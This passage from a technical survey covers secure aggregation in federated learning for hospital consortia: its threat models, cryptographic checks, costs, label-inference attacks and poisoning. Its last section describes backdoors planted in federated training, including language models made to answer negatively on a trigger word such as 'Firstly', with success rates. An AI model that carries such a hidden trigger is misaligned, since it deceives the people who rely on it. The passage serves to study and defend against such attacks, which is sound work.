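Morona-Mínguez and colleagues give two reasons for leaving malicious participants out of their threat model. The first is the common argument that participants are bound by contracts and share interests, so the server is the greater risk. The second is that it is unclear whether aggregation methods that resist false updates work with existing secure aggregation.

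The proof also assumes that the server follows the rules, an assumption that matters for threshold encryption in general. A malicious server could present A's ciphertext as the encrypted total and ask the hospitals to decrypt it. Each $h_i$ would look normal, but together they would reveal A's update. The hospitals can prevent this if they receive all five ciphertexts and repeat the addition themselves. Any one hospital can still block the result, because decryption needs all five, whereas with a shared key four hospitals can carry on without the fifth.

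### Updates split between servers

Additive secret sharing needs no decryption key. A hospital picks a random number and sends it to one server, then sends the difference between its update and that number to another. Modulo 100, the hospitals might send these shares:

| Hospital | Update | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 31 | 77 |
| B | −3 | 64 | 33 |
| C | 6 | 90 | 16 |
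| D | 3 | 12 | 91 |
| E | −4 | 45 | 51 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 10 | 42 | 68 |

Each server sees only random-looking numbers and announces the sum of its column. Together, 42 and 68 make 110, which is 10 modulo 100.

If the operators of the two servers compare A's shares, they get 31 + 77 = 108 and know that A sent 8. They can do this for every hospital and every stored round, and the hospitals cannot detect it. A contract that names two companies as operators is therefore not enough. If both companies belong to the same group, one manager may be able to order the exchange, and if both rent machines through the same administrator's account, one stolen password may expose both sets of shares.

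Adding a third server does not necessarily help. Jin and colleagues rely on reputation to keep their three servers honest and allow for only one corrupted, semi-honest server, so two affiliated operators would exceed the threshold. They say the framework would withstand deviating servers if stronger components replaced the current ones.

A server that deviates alone can falsify the result. If server 2 announces 98 instead of 68, the total becomes 40 and the hospitals cannot tell. In a poorly designed protocol, the server can also break privacy. Suppose the servers first agree on whose shares have arrived, and server 2 claims to have received only A's. Server 1 then announces 31, and server 2 adds its own share, 77, and obtains A's value, 8. The servers can prevent this by refusing to announce a sum over too few hospitals.

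*FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025) also hides the model from the participants. They train in pairs, and each partner holds only a share of the model and of the pair's data. Two servers then add up shares of the updates. The design requires one server to be trustworthy, the other to be semi-honest, and neither to collude with anyone. The trusted server assigns new pairs each round and relays their messages, so that partners do not know each other and cannot collude.

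Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini argue that formal agreements and privacy laws limit the risk that participants deviate. They exclude poisoning and malicious participants, leaving defences against them to future work. They also criticise other designs for handing data or models to outside servers that must not collude. Their own design, FuSeFL, does not hand complete datasets to outsiders, but it too depends on servers that do not collude. Because of how the shares work, the two servers could read the model and each pair's update if they pooled their shares. Two partners who found each other could also reconstruct the model, and in a small consortium a partner's identity may be easy to guess. The design makes no promise about what a participant could gain by deviating during the joint training, so that remains an open question.

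### A notary to check the sum

An additional party can also check the server's work. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) adapts masked aggregation to hospitals that train on recordings of brain activity. Its four variants cover a semi-honest and a malicious server, each with and without a notary that must not collude with the server.

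The notary publishes random lists of numbers. For each list, a hospital multiplies its update by the list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It sends the result, called a tag, to the notary. The hospitals' tags for a list add up to the tag of their total update. For a model with two weights and the list (1, 2), a correct total of (10, 4) has the tag 10 + 2 × 4 = 18. If the server announces (11, 4), the tag is 19 instead of 18, and the hospitals reject the round.

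But the server knows the list before it announces the total, so it could announce (12, 3), which also has the tag 18. The experiments used five lists for a model with 60,034 weights, so many false totals would pass. Rajabi and Toorani acknowledge this and claim to provide only a lightweight consistency check. The server also tells the notary which hospitals took part, so it can leave one out of both the total and the list of contributors. A notary that colluded with the server could approve any total.

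In the semi-honest variant, a malicious server can expose a hospital by lying about dropouts, as described earlier. With ten participants, each splits its secrets among five neighbours, and three shares recover a secret, so the server needs only one neighbour's help.

The variant for the malicious setting adds signed statements about who took part, though it assumes an honest setup phase. Over 100 rounds with ten participants, these checks raised aggregation time from 9 seconds to 26, but the whole run took about 9,900 seconds either way. Rajabi and Toorani exclude malicious participants and did not simulate dropouts or a cheating server, so their experiments measure the time the safeguards add but provide no evidence that the safeguards stop an attack.

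### Different columns about the same people

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different information about the same people. Suppose hospital A knows which patients later had a heart attack, and hospital B has blood test results for many of the same patients. Hospital A holds the labels, which are the outcomes the model should learn to predict. Hospital B holds only features, which are the data the model uses to make predictions.

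The hospitals first have to find the patients they share. Private set intersection protocols find the entries common to two lists and hide the rest. Jin and colleagues treat this step as a separate problem and leave it to such a protocol. Because they assume semi-honest participants, they can assume that both lists are genuine. If B deviates, it could add people it never treated to its list. If the protocol then shows B which names match, B learns that these people are A's patients. A protocol with malicious security would not prevent this, because B can still choose its input.

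Rajabi and Toorani include a matching module that finds patients who appear at several hospitals. The hospitals use a shared secret key to convert names into bit patterns, and the server looks for similar patterns. If E gives the server this key, the server can convert known names the same way and search for them among the patients. Rajabi and Toorani left the module out of their experiments because the recordings came without usable names.

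During training, B runs its part of the model on each patient and sends A the output. A combines this with its own part, compares the prediction with the label and returns a gradient, which B uses to adjust its part. In the simplest designs, A only adds up the scores from both sides and converts them into probabilities. The gradient for each patient is then the predicted probabilities minus the true label, which is 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for the others. If the model gives three possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the third is correct, B receives 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7. The only negative number marks the correct diagnosis. *LEA* (2026) reports that this inference can be up to 100% accurate. B can make it while following every rule, so the semi-honest assumption does not protect the labels.

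Combining the gradients of several patients helps only if there are enough of them. Suppose a batch contains two patients, and B has the blood values 2 and 1 for one of them, Anna, and 1 and 3 for the other, Ben. In logistic regression, a simple statistical model, B's gradient is the sum of the patients' values, each multiplied by the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for a heart attack and 0 otherwise. If B receives the gradient (−0.5, 1), only one pair of multipliers fits:

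$$-0.5 \times (2, 1) + 0.5 \times (1, 3) = (-0.5,\ 1)$$

Anna's multiplier is negative, so she had the heart attack. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) explains that this attack works if the batch has no more patients than B has columns and the model starts with small weights. It also mentions an active version that is more practical, even when the parties train under homomorphic encryption. For other models, *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) describes a search for the labels that best reproduce the gradient of a batch.

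In Jin and colleagues' design, three servers run the shared part of the model on secret shares and release only batch gradients with added noise. Participants use these gradients to estimate how to adjust their own parts of the model. This limits what party B can infer if it follows the protocol, as long as no two servers collude.

### When the party without labels cheats

A can make its side of the model more complex so that the signs of the gradient no longer reveal the labels. B can respond with an attack called model completion, in which B takes the part of the model it trained, adds a final layer to predict labels, and fits that layer using a few patients whose outcomes it already knows. *KDk* (2024) distinguishes the semi-honest form of this attack from an active one, in which B also enlarges its own training steps to make the joint model rely more on B's part.

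In a simplified example, the model predicts a risk score by adding one number from A's part and one from B's, both starting at 0, and the correct score for a patient is 10. Each part ends up at 5 if both learn at the same speed, but if B makes its steps four times as large, B's part reaches 8 and A's reaches 2. The prediction is still correct, but B's part now contains more of the information about the outcome, and A does not see how B computes its steps.

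Label inference may be less of a danger than these attacks suggest. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) measured how much label information each layer contains and found much less in the part of the model held by the party without labels than in the label owner's part. Model completion is therefore weaker evidence of a general failure than the attack on per-patient gradients, which reads the label directly.

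### When the label owner cheats

Encrypting the gradients protects the labels but does not protect B from A. *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE* (Xu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) adds this encryption to a system for training decision trees. The earlier version assumed full mutual trust, and B could recover labels from the gradients it received. In the new version, A encrypts each patient's gradient. B sorts the patients into ranges by blood value, adds up the encrypted gradients in each range and returns the sums. A decrypts them and chooses where to split the tree. The system ran 4.6 to 36 times as fast as an existing encrypted alternative.

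Because B cannot see what A has encrypted, A could replace the gradients with 1, 2, 4 and 8 for four patients and 0 for everyone else. If B then returns a sum of 5 for the highest range of some blood value, A knows that the patients assigned 1 and 4 are in that range and the other two are not. B returns sums for all its columns, so A would learn these patients' approximate values in each column, though not necessarily what the column measures. With a 2,048-bit encryption key, one pass could cover about 2,000 patients. This attack is hypothetical, but it only requires B to follow the protocol. Xu and colleagues promise protection only against honest-but-curious parties, which excludes an A that encrypts false gradients.

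## How can cryptography stop or expose parties that break the rules, and at what cost?

Hospital A could encrypt false gradients to learn hospital B's blood values, because B cannot see what A encrypts. Malicious security prevents attacks like this by making each party show that it followed the protocol, without revealing its data. If most of the parties that combine the updates are honest, they can obtain the correct total even if the others cheat. A hospital can still submit a false update, so the content of updates needs separate checks.

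### Commitments and proofs

A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, like the locked box in the coin toss between A and B. *Armadillo* uses Pedersen commitments, which have the form

$$\text{com}(v) = G^v H^r$$

where $G$ and $H$ are fixed elements of a suitable group and $r$ is a random number that hides $v$. To open the same commitment as a different value, a party would have to know which power of $G$ equals $H$, and nobody knows a practical way to compute this in a large group.

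Multiplying commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. If the five hospitals publish commitments to their updates of 8, −3, 6, 3 and −4, the product is a commitment to 10. Secure aggregation can give the server the sum of the five random numbers along with the sum of the updates. The server can then open the product to prove that the total is 10, but it cannot open the product as 40. The hospitals can therefore verify the total without seeing each other's updates.

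A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true but reveals nothing else. Suppose hospital E wants to show that it knows the secret $s$ behind a public value $S = g^s$. E picks a random $k$ and sends $g^k$. The verifier replies with a random challenge $c$, E answers with $z = k + cs$, and the verifier accepts if

$$g^z = g^k \cdot S^c$$

The answer does not reveal $s$, because $k$ is random and E uses it only once. Someone who does not know $s$ can prepare a correct answer for only one guessed challenge, because correct answers to two challenges with the same $k$ would reveal $s$. In practice, E usually computes the challenge itself as a hash of its first message, which saves an exchange. *Mario*, by Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu, uses this kind of check to confirm that several servers have correctly added up their parts of a public key.

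Participants in Armadillo must prove that they correctly encrypted an update with thousands of entries. Proving each entry separately would be slow, so they combine all entries into one equation. The notary described earlier also combined entries, but the server could pass off the false total (12, 3) as (10, 4) because it knew the notary's multipliers, 1 and 2, in advance. In Armadillo the multipliers are $1, r, r^2$ and so on, and nobody knows $r$ until the participant has committed to its values. The two totals would then match only if $10 + 4r = 12 + 3r$, which requires $r = 2$. Two different lists of $\ell$ numbers give the same combined value for at most $\ell - 1$ values of $r$. Armadillo picks $r$ from more than $2^{252}$ values, so even with a million entries a false statement passes with probability below $2^{-230}$.

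### Shares that anyone can check

Verifiable secret sharing would have exposed hospital C when it reported a share of 42 instead of 41 in the earlier example. *Aion* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses Feldman's scheme, in which the owner of the secret also publishes commitments to the line on which the shares lie.

In the example, the secret was 20 and the slope was 7, so the owner publishes $g^{20}$ and $g^7$. C's share is the height of the line at 3, and anyone can test it:

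$$g^{41} = g^{20} \cdot (g^7)^3$$

A share of 42 fails this test, whether the owner sent C a wrong share or C later reports one. The owner must publish the commitments over a channel that guarantees everyone sees the same ones. The secret must also be a long random number, because an attacker could find a secret as small as 20 by trying every possibility.

The test also works for sums. If each server adds up the shares it received from all hospitals, the other servers can check its sum against the product of the hospitals' commitments. The servers can then recover the sum of the secrets without recovering any individual secret.

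### Authentication codes

An authentication code stops a server from falsifying a total by changing its own share, as server 2 did earlier. The code gives the value a tag, which is the value multiplied by a secret key. The servers hold the key and the tag in shares, as they do the value, so neither server knows the key or the tag.

Suppose the servers calculate modulo the prime 101 and the key is 37. After adding up the five hospitals' shares, they hold the following numbers:

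| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 70 | 68 | 37 |
| Total | 52 | 59 | 10 |
| Tag (key × total) | 90 | 78 | 67 |

The tags add up correctly because the sum of the products equals the key times the sum of the values. To announce the total, the servers exchange their shares of it, 52 and 59, and both get 10 modulo 101. Each server then multiplies the announced total by its share of the key and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. Server 1 gets 90 − 10 × 70, which is 97 modulo 101, and server 2 gets 78 − 10 × 68, which is 4. The two results add up to 0 modulo 101, so the total passes the check. The servers commit to these results before revealing them, so that neither can adjust its own to fit the other's.

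Suppose server 2 sends 89 instead of 59 to change the total to 40. Server 1 calculates 90 − 40 × 70, which is 17, so server 2 would have to send 84 to pass the check. The formula gives 85, so the check fails. To correct its answer, server 2 would need to know 37 × 30, the key times the change it made, but it knows only its own share of the key.

In general, let $\alpha$ be the key, $x$ the true value, $m = \alpha x$ its tag, $\delta$ the change to the value and $\varepsilon$ the cheat's correction in the check. The check adds up to

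$$m - \alpha(x + \delta) + \varepsilon = \varepsilon - \alpha\delta$$

This is zero only if $\alpha = \varepsilon/\delta$, so finding the right correction amounts to guessing the key. Because server 1's share of the key is random, all 101 keys are equally likely to server 2, and its cheat succeeds with probability 1/101. For a prime $p$ the probability is $1/p$, which is negligible when $p$ has 64 bits or more.

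Computers calculate fastest modulo a power of two, but authentication with a secret key is weaker there. A cheating party that adds $2^{k-1}$ to a value modulo $2^k$ must also correct the value's authentication tag. The right correction depends only on whether the key is odd or even, so the party has a 1/2 chance of guessing it. *AlphaFL*, by Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, uses a known scheme that calculates modulo $2^{k+s}$, takes only the last $k$ bits as the value and draws key shares of $s$ random bits. The largest power of two that can divide a change to the value is then $2^{k-1}$, so a successful correction determines at least $s+1$ bits of the key, which is enough to determine the share the cheating party doesn't know. The probability of success is $2^{-s}$, and *AlphaFL* sets $s$ to 63.

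### Who computes the tags

Each hospital's update needs a tag before the servers start adding the updates, but computing the tag requires a key that is supposed to stay secret. In the more efficient version of AlphaFL, each server sends the hospitals its share of the key. Each hospital then computes its own tag and splits the update and the tag between the servers, which test them with a random combination. A hospital that sends wrong tags passes this test with probability at most $2^{-63}$.

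But all hospitals receive the same key. If hospital E passes it to server 2, that server can change any hospital's shares and correct the tags to match. The more resource-intensive version of AlphaFL prevents this by keeping the key from the hospitals. Hospital A and server 1 run a separate protocol that multiplies A's update by server 1's share of the key and gives each of them a random-looking share of the product. The servers compute the rest of the tag from what they already hold. Cheating now goes undetected with probability at most about $2^{-57}$, even if a hospital and a server work together.

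The same danger can affect general-purpose software such as MP-SPDZ, a toolkit for secure multi-party computation. Jiang and colleagues argue that the input protocol in the version they examined is secure if participants and servers do not collude, but that a colluding participant and server can work out the honest server's share of the key.

### What an honest majority adds

The two versions of AlphaFL also show how much time and data transfer an honest majority can save. Of the three parties made up of a hospital and the two servers, the faster version assumes that at most one is corrupt, while the slower version allows two. In tests with 10 to 40 participants and models of 100,000 or 300,000 weights, the slower version took about 15 times as long and sent about 41 times as much data.

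With more than two servers, an honest majority also makes guaranteed output possible. Suppose $n$ servers hold shares of a decryption key, any $t$ of them can decrypt, and $c$ of them are malicious. Privacy requires $t$ to be greater than $c$, because otherwise the malicious servers could decrypt single updates. Guaranteed output requires that the $n - c$ honest servers can decrypt without the others, so $t$ can be at most $n - c$. Both conditions can hold only if

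$$c + 1 \leq t \leq n - c$$

and therefore only if $c$ is less than half of $n$. With two servers, a single malicious one already breaks this condition, so a two-server system cannot do better than security with abort. Five hospitals that each run a server have these options:

| Servers needed to decrypt | Malicious servers that privacy withstands | Servers that can refuse to help |
|---|---|---|
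| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

If a check in AlphaFL fails, the servers stop, and any corrupted party can also stop the protocol by falsely reporting a failure. Each server can then blame the other, and there is no third server to help the hospitals decide which is at fault. Five hospitals could investigate and restart the protocol, but a malicious server could keep stopping it until they replaced that server.

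### What the systems promise

Helen (2019) was an early attempt to provide malicious security for organisations that both cooperate and compete, but it trains only linear models. The later systems below protect the addition of updates, so they are not tied to one kind of model. Designs with two servers are usually compared with Elsa (2023), by Rathee and colleagues.

| System | Servers | Who may be malicious | What the design promises |
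|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa | 2 | One server, and participants | Privacy, but not a correct total if a server cheats |
| AlphaFL, cheaper version | 2 | One server or any number of participants, not colluding | Privacy and a correct total, or abort |
| AlphaFL, costlier version | 2 | One server colluding with participants | Privacy and a correct total, or abort |
| Mario | Several | Fewer than half the servers, and all but two participants | Privacy and guaranteed output |
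| Aion | Several | Fewer than a third of the servers, and all but two participants | Privacy, and a total despite cheating |
| Armadillo | 1 | Participants, up to a limit; the server is semi-honest | Privacy, and a total that malicious participants cannot disrupt |

All six rows include some check on the size of updates, though in Mario and Aion it is an optional part.

### The price of a correct total with two servers

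Jiang and colleagues ran Elsa and both versions of AlphaFL on one machine, with a simulated network that carried 10 gigabits per second. A single aggregation took this long:

| Participants | Weights | Elsa | AlphaFL, no collusion | AlphaFL, collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.4 s | 1.9 s | 29 s |
| 40 | 100,000 | 4.0 s | 7.2 s | 111 s |
| 10 | 300,000 | 4.5 s | 5.6 s | 85 s |
| 40 | 300,000 | 12.2 s | 21.4 s | 338 s |

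The version of the protocol that withstands collusion took 19 to 28 times as long as Elsa and sent about 39 times as much data. The paper's abstract reports 25% to 79% more running time than Elsa, but that figure applies only to the version that does not withstand collusion, even though it comes directly after a description of one that does. The choice between them depends on whether a hospital might plausibly help a server cheat, which is hard to rule out if one of the hospitals operates that server.

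The same paper includes a test close to the size of a small consortium, with four participants and a model of about 62,000 weights:

| System | Servers | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFL, no collusion | 2 | 0.6 s | 200 MB |
| AlphaFL, collusion | 2 | 7.8 s | 8,201 MB |
| RoFL | 1 | 1,848 s | 68 MB |
| VeriFL | 1 | 5.8 s | 2.4 MB |
| e-SeaFL | 1, with 3 helpers | 97 s | 2.6 MB |

These times do not rank the systems fairly. RoFL limits the size of updates with zero-knowledge proofs, whereas VeriFL and e-SeaFL only let participants verify the total. The systems also represented weights with different precision, and Jiang and colleagues added up the running times in different ways. Still, the table shows that extra security can require either more computing time or more data transfer. RoFL's participants spent most of the half hour generating proofs, while AlphaFL avoids such proofs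 but sends far more data.

### Getting a result although servers cheat

In Mario, the servers jointly hold a decryption key. Each hospital encrypts its update once, sends the ciphertext to a lead server and sends a hash of it to the others. The servers compare hashes to check that they all have the same ciphertexts, and each server adds them up itself. The other servers decrypt only a total they have computed themselves, so a malicious server cannot pass off one hospital's ciphertext as the encrypted total.

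Every server that helps decrypt also proves that it did so correctly. If a proof fails, the others replace that server and try again. In a simulation with 30 servers, just over half of them honest, an honest server had to replace helpers about three times on average before it had a group with no cheating servers. The hospitals then accept the total whose hash most servers report.

Mario treats the model the same way. The servers generate the first model from a common random seed, and a hospital trains on it only if its hash matches the one reported by more than half of the servers. The hospitals then update their own copies with the verified totals. A malicious minority of servers therefore cannot send A a different model from everyone else's, or distribute one designed to leak data.

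Nguyen and colleagues tested Mario with 1,000 participants and a model of 44,426 weights:

| Protocol | Time for one aggregation |
|---|---|
| Mario, semi-honest | 0.18 s |
| Mario, malicious, without checks on updates | 11.4 s |
| Mario, malicious, with checks on updates | 123.1 s |
| Elsa | 38.7 s |

The paper's headline result, that Mario is 3.40 times as fast as Elsa, uses Mario's time without checks on updates, 11.4 seconds. Elsa is designed to check the size of updates, so Mario's time with those checks, 123.1 seconds, is the more suitable figure. By that measure, Mario took about three times as long as Elsa. This comparison is uncertain because Nguyen and colleagues estimated the time for the checks partly from another paper's measurements and left out the broadcast channel between the servers. Comparing Mario with and without its protections is more informative. Protection against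 malicious parties multiplied the aggregation time by about 60, and the checks on updates multiplied it by another 11.

Setup adds little time. With ten servers, of which any six can decrypt, generating and verifying the keys took about 7 seconds, and a consortium has to do this only once. The design is still new, though. Nguyen and colleagues credit the team behind a competing protocol with finding a security flaw in the original version, and they only sketch a proof that the result is guaranteed to be correct.

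Aion avoids both decryption and zero-knowledge proofs. Each participant shares one secret with the servers at the start and derives a fresh mask from it in every round. The mask computed from the sum of all secrets equals the sum of all masks, apart from a small error that rounding removes. The servers therefore only need to recover the sum of the secrets, and they check each other's shares with the Feldman test. In a test with 4,096 participants, 8 servers and a model of 10,000 weights, this took each server 0.075 seconds, compared with 42 seconds for Flamingo, which recovers masks for each participant separately.

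This shortcut is dangerous for a consortium in which the same hospitals take part in every round. Suppose all five hospitals join one round and E loses its connection in the next. The servers recover the sum of five secrets and then the sum of four. The difference is E's secret, which lets them compute all of E's past and future masks. Liu and colleagues prevent this by randomly assigning participants to groups so that groups from different rounds do not overlap, but five hospitals are too few for that. With their alternative, the servers recover only the round's total mask, not the sum of the secrets. It took 0.085 seconds in the same test and is the better choice for such a consortium.

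The optional check on updates weakens Aion's privacy much more. Aion keeps the masks small so that the servers can judge the size of a masked update. In the recommended setting, a mask is at most 20% of the largest entry in the previous total. If that entry was 10, the mask on A's update of 8 is at most 2, so the servers learn that the update lies between 6 and 10. In the 2017 protocol, a masked 8 could stand for any number. Liu and colleagues tested whether known attacks can reconstruct data from lightly masked updates, but these tests are weaker evidence than a proof.

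Aion's servers agree on each step through a voting protocol that works if fewer than a third of them are malicious. However, the ideal computation in the security analysis still lets the adversary force an abort, so the security definition alone does not guarantee the promised result.

### One server and disruptive participants

Many consortia have only one server, and in the 2017 protocol a single participant could ruin the sum by sending a wrong share. Armadillo prevents this in three rounds of messages. Each participant encrypts its update with a short key and splits the key among helpers chosen from the participants. The server adds up the encrypted updates, the helpers add up their key shares, and the server uses the sum of the keys to decrypt the total.

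A malicious participant might send a valid share to one helper and an invalid one to another. The helpers would then add up keys from different sets of participants, and their sums would not combine into a correct total for any set. Armadillo therefore lets a helper file a complaint that the server can verify. Suppose participants use a helper's public key to encrypt a number by cubing it modulo 33, and the helper receives the ciphertext 31. The helper reveals that this decrypts to 4, and the server confirms that $4^3 = 64$, which is 31 modulo 33. If 4 does not match the participant's commitment, the server excludes the participant. A malicious helper cannot frame anyone by revealing a different number, because only 4 passes the test. If a helper later sends a wrong sum of shares, the server can correct it as long as enough of the other sums are right.

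*Armadillo* compares this with ACORN-robust, an earlier protocol that offers similar protection but needs more than ten rounds for 1,000 participants. The server has to wait for slow devices in each round, so reducing the number of rounds can matter more than reducing computation. This is unlikely to be true for five hospitals with permanent connections.

Armadillo is also unsuitable for five hospitals as it stands. It packs a key of 256 numbers into a single set of shares, which requires more than 256 helpers, or at least 427 if a tenth of them are malicious and another tenth drop out. Five hospitals could instead share each of the 256 numbers separately. *Armadillo* rejects this method only because it is too inefficient for large groups.

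The assumption of a semi-honest server is harder to remove. The proof for the malicious variant of the 2017 protocol requires the simulator to adjust the masks afterwards, which it cannot do if participants must also commit to their masks and prove that they computed them correctly. *Armadillo* points out that RoFL and a second version of ACORN claim privacy against a malicious server, even though this obstacle applies to both and neither paper contains a formal proof. The protocols may still be secure against such a server, and a different kind of proof might show this, but a consortium should not treat the claim as established.

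OPA and Willow, both from 2024, need even fewer messages than Armadillo because each participant sends only one per sum. A committee then helps the server decrypt the total. According to Nguyen and colleagues, whose own work competes with these designs, protocols of this type either do not cover malicious committee members or require a fixed set of participants, and against malicious parties they guarantee privacy with abort but not a correct result. Their assessment suggests that the two designs mainly address unreliable phones, which a consortium of hospitals does not have.

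### What a small consortium pays for

Most of the overhead comes from a few operations. In the higher-overhead version of AlphaFL, multiplying updates by the hidden key took 87% to 92% of the running time and caused about 98% of the traffic. In Armadillo, a participant with about 16,000 weights needed less than 0.1 seconds to encrypt its update, share its key and compute the commitments, but more than 16 seconds to produce the proofs. Most of the proof time went into proving that no entry of the update was too large.

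Some published timings also leave out preparatory work. AlphaFL's servers prepare 32 pairs of shared random bits for every weight in every participant's update, or 32 million pairs per round for ten participants and 100,000 weights. The servers can do this while the participants train, but the measured times do not include it.

These costs grow with the size of the model, so the number of hospitals matters less than the number of weights they train. For five hospitals and a model of 10 million weights, the published measurements lead to the following rough estimates, assuming that costs keep growing in proportion:

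| Protection | Time per round | 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFL, no collusion | 1.5 minutes | 5 hours |
| AlphaFL, collusion | 24 minutes | 3 days |
| Mario's proofs about updates, computed by each hospital | 4 hours | 33 days |

The estimates come from different machines and cover different guarantees, so they indicate scale, not which system is better. The second row also assumes the fast network used in the original test. The protocol would send about 1.6 terabytes per round, which would take more than three and a half hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second.

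If the same hospitals train only 100,000 weights, the slower version of AlphaFL takes about 14 seconds per round, or 48 minutes for 200 rounds. If a whole round takes about 99 seconds, as in Rajabi and Toorani's experiment with a somewhat smaller model, the hospitals would hardly notice the delay, even with protection against collusion. They can also reduce the total delay by training longer between rounds, since the protocol slows each aggregation but not each training step.

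A consortium with a large model can avoid the most computationally demanding operations by arranging for most of its servers to be honest. Five hospitals that each run a server need no outside operator and can obtain a correct total even if two of them cheat. But an intruder who takes over a hospital's network may control both a participant and a server.

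## What can be done about a participant that submits false updates?

Even with malicious security, an intruder who controls hospital E's training program can enter a false update at the start, and the servers will then add it correctly, just as they would a true one.

For the single weight in the earlier example, hospitals A to D send 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8. Suppose the server takes a simple average. If E sends $x$, the average is $(0.8 + x)/5$, so E can set it to −2 by sending −10.8. With $n$ participants, E can reach any target $T$ by sending

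$$u_E = nT - \sum_{k \neq E} u_k$$

E does not need to know the other updates exactly. If its estimate of their sum is off by $e$, the average misses the target by only $e/n$. Even if E assumes that the other updates add up to zero, it sends −10 and gets an average of −1.84. By doing this for every weight, E can replace the shared model with one of its own, which *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) calls a model replacement attack.

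### Damage and backdoors

Some poisoning makes the model worse for everyone, which is easy to notice only when accuracy drops a lot. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that if an attack holds a model at 80% accuracy, its owners may never learn that honest training would have reached 85%.

A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger, but leaves its behaviour on other inputs almost unchanged. For example, a model for chest scans might report healthy lungs whenever a small white mark appears in one corner. Testing the model on scans without the mark would not reveal this.

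*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) planted such a backdoor in a small image model that ten participants trained to recognise sketches. The attackers added a white pattern to a fifth of their training images, labelled them "donut", and otherwise followed the protocol. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models, again with ten participants. In one group of tests, the trigger made LLaMA2-7B give negative answers. These attackers also enlarged their updates by a fifth.

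In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026), no participant is malicious. The attacker publishes poisoned text, and some participants unknowingly train on it. One of the triggers was the ordinary word "Firstly". The table gives the share of inputs with a trigger for which the backdoor worked under plain averaging:

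| Experiment | Participants with poisoned data, out of 10 | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, sketches | 1 | 0.7% |
| | 3 | 22% |
| | 5 | 31% |
| Chen and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B | up to 4 | 44% to 92%, depending on the attack |
| Zhao and colleagues, two language models | 1 | under 1% |
| | 4 | over 60% |
| | 10 | 93% to nearly 100% |

In the sketch experiment, accuracy on normal images fell by at most 0.8 percentage points. The success rates were still rising when training ended after 50 rounds. The participants trained only the model's last layer, which makes a backdoor harder to plant. Each figure comes from a single run.

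In two of these experiments, one participant in ten achieved almost nothing, but those participants sent updates of ordinary size. A participant can avoid this limitation by enlarging its update, as in the algebra above.

The number of attackers can also be a poor guide to the harm they do. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran a second attack in which the attackers labelled all their circles as donuts. Three attackers made the model misread 12.6% of circles, while five attackers had no effect. The three held 64% of all the circles in the training data, and the five held only 21%. In a medical consortium, false labels from a hospital that treats most of the patients with a rare disease could do more harm than false labels from several other hospitals.

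All participants in Zhao's experiment followed the protocol exactly, so even a consortium whose members are all semi-honest can end up with a backdoored model. This could happen if, for instance, three of five hospitals bought labelled scans from the same supplier, and the supplier had tampered with them.

### Hidden updates are hard to inspect

Most defences against poisoning compare the participants' updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Secure aggregation is fast because masked or encrypted numbers are easy to add, but they are hard to compare. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hidden comparison must always take as many steps as the most difficult case, since stopping early would reveal something about the numbers. Sorting the updates or finding their median takes many of these comparisons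 for every weight.

In input validation, a participant proves that its update satisfies a rule, so the update doesn't have to be compared with anyone else's. The rule usually limits the update's size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, although some systems limit each entry separately.

### Proving that an update is small

Suppose no entry may exceed 10 in either direction, and A wants to prove that its 8 is within the limit. Every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares, so A can find four numbers whose squares fill the gap between $8^2$ and $10^2$:

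$$10^2 = 8^2 + 5^2 + 3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2$$

A commits to these numbers and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the equation holds. For an entry of 12, the gap would be 100 − 144 = −44, and no squares add up to a negative number.

But the proof systems calculate modulo a prime, which would allow a participant to cheat. Modulo 101, −44 is the same as 57, and 57 is $7^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 + 0^2$, so an entry of 12 would pass. *Armadillo* therefore also requires a rougher proof that all the numbers in the equation are too small for the sum to wrap around. Its 253-bit prime leaves plenty of room for them. A limit on the whole update needs four extra numbers in total, while a limit on every entry needs several per entry. For about 16,000 weights, the proof for the whole update took 2 seconds and the proof for every entry took 6.

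Bell and colleagues mainly reduced the amount of data that such proofs add. With 1,000 participants and about 262,000 weights, each participant sends roughly the following:

| System | Data sent per participant | If an update breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.7 MB | |
| Secure aggregation without checks | 1.0 MB | The server does not notice |
| ACORN, detecting version | 1.0 MB | The round stops |
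| ACORN, robust version | 1.4 MB | The server removes the update |
| RoFL | over 51 MB | The round stops |
| EIFFeL | 240,000 MB, extrapolated | The server removes the update |

RoFL needs so much data because each participant sends a separate commitment for every weight. In EIFFeL, the participants check each other's updates jointly, and the data each one sends grows with the square of the number of participants. This rules it out for 1,000 phones but not for five hospitals. If the published figures scale in proportion, each hospital would send about 6 MB for the same model, less than with RoFL. EIFFeL can also check updates against more complicated rules than a size limit.

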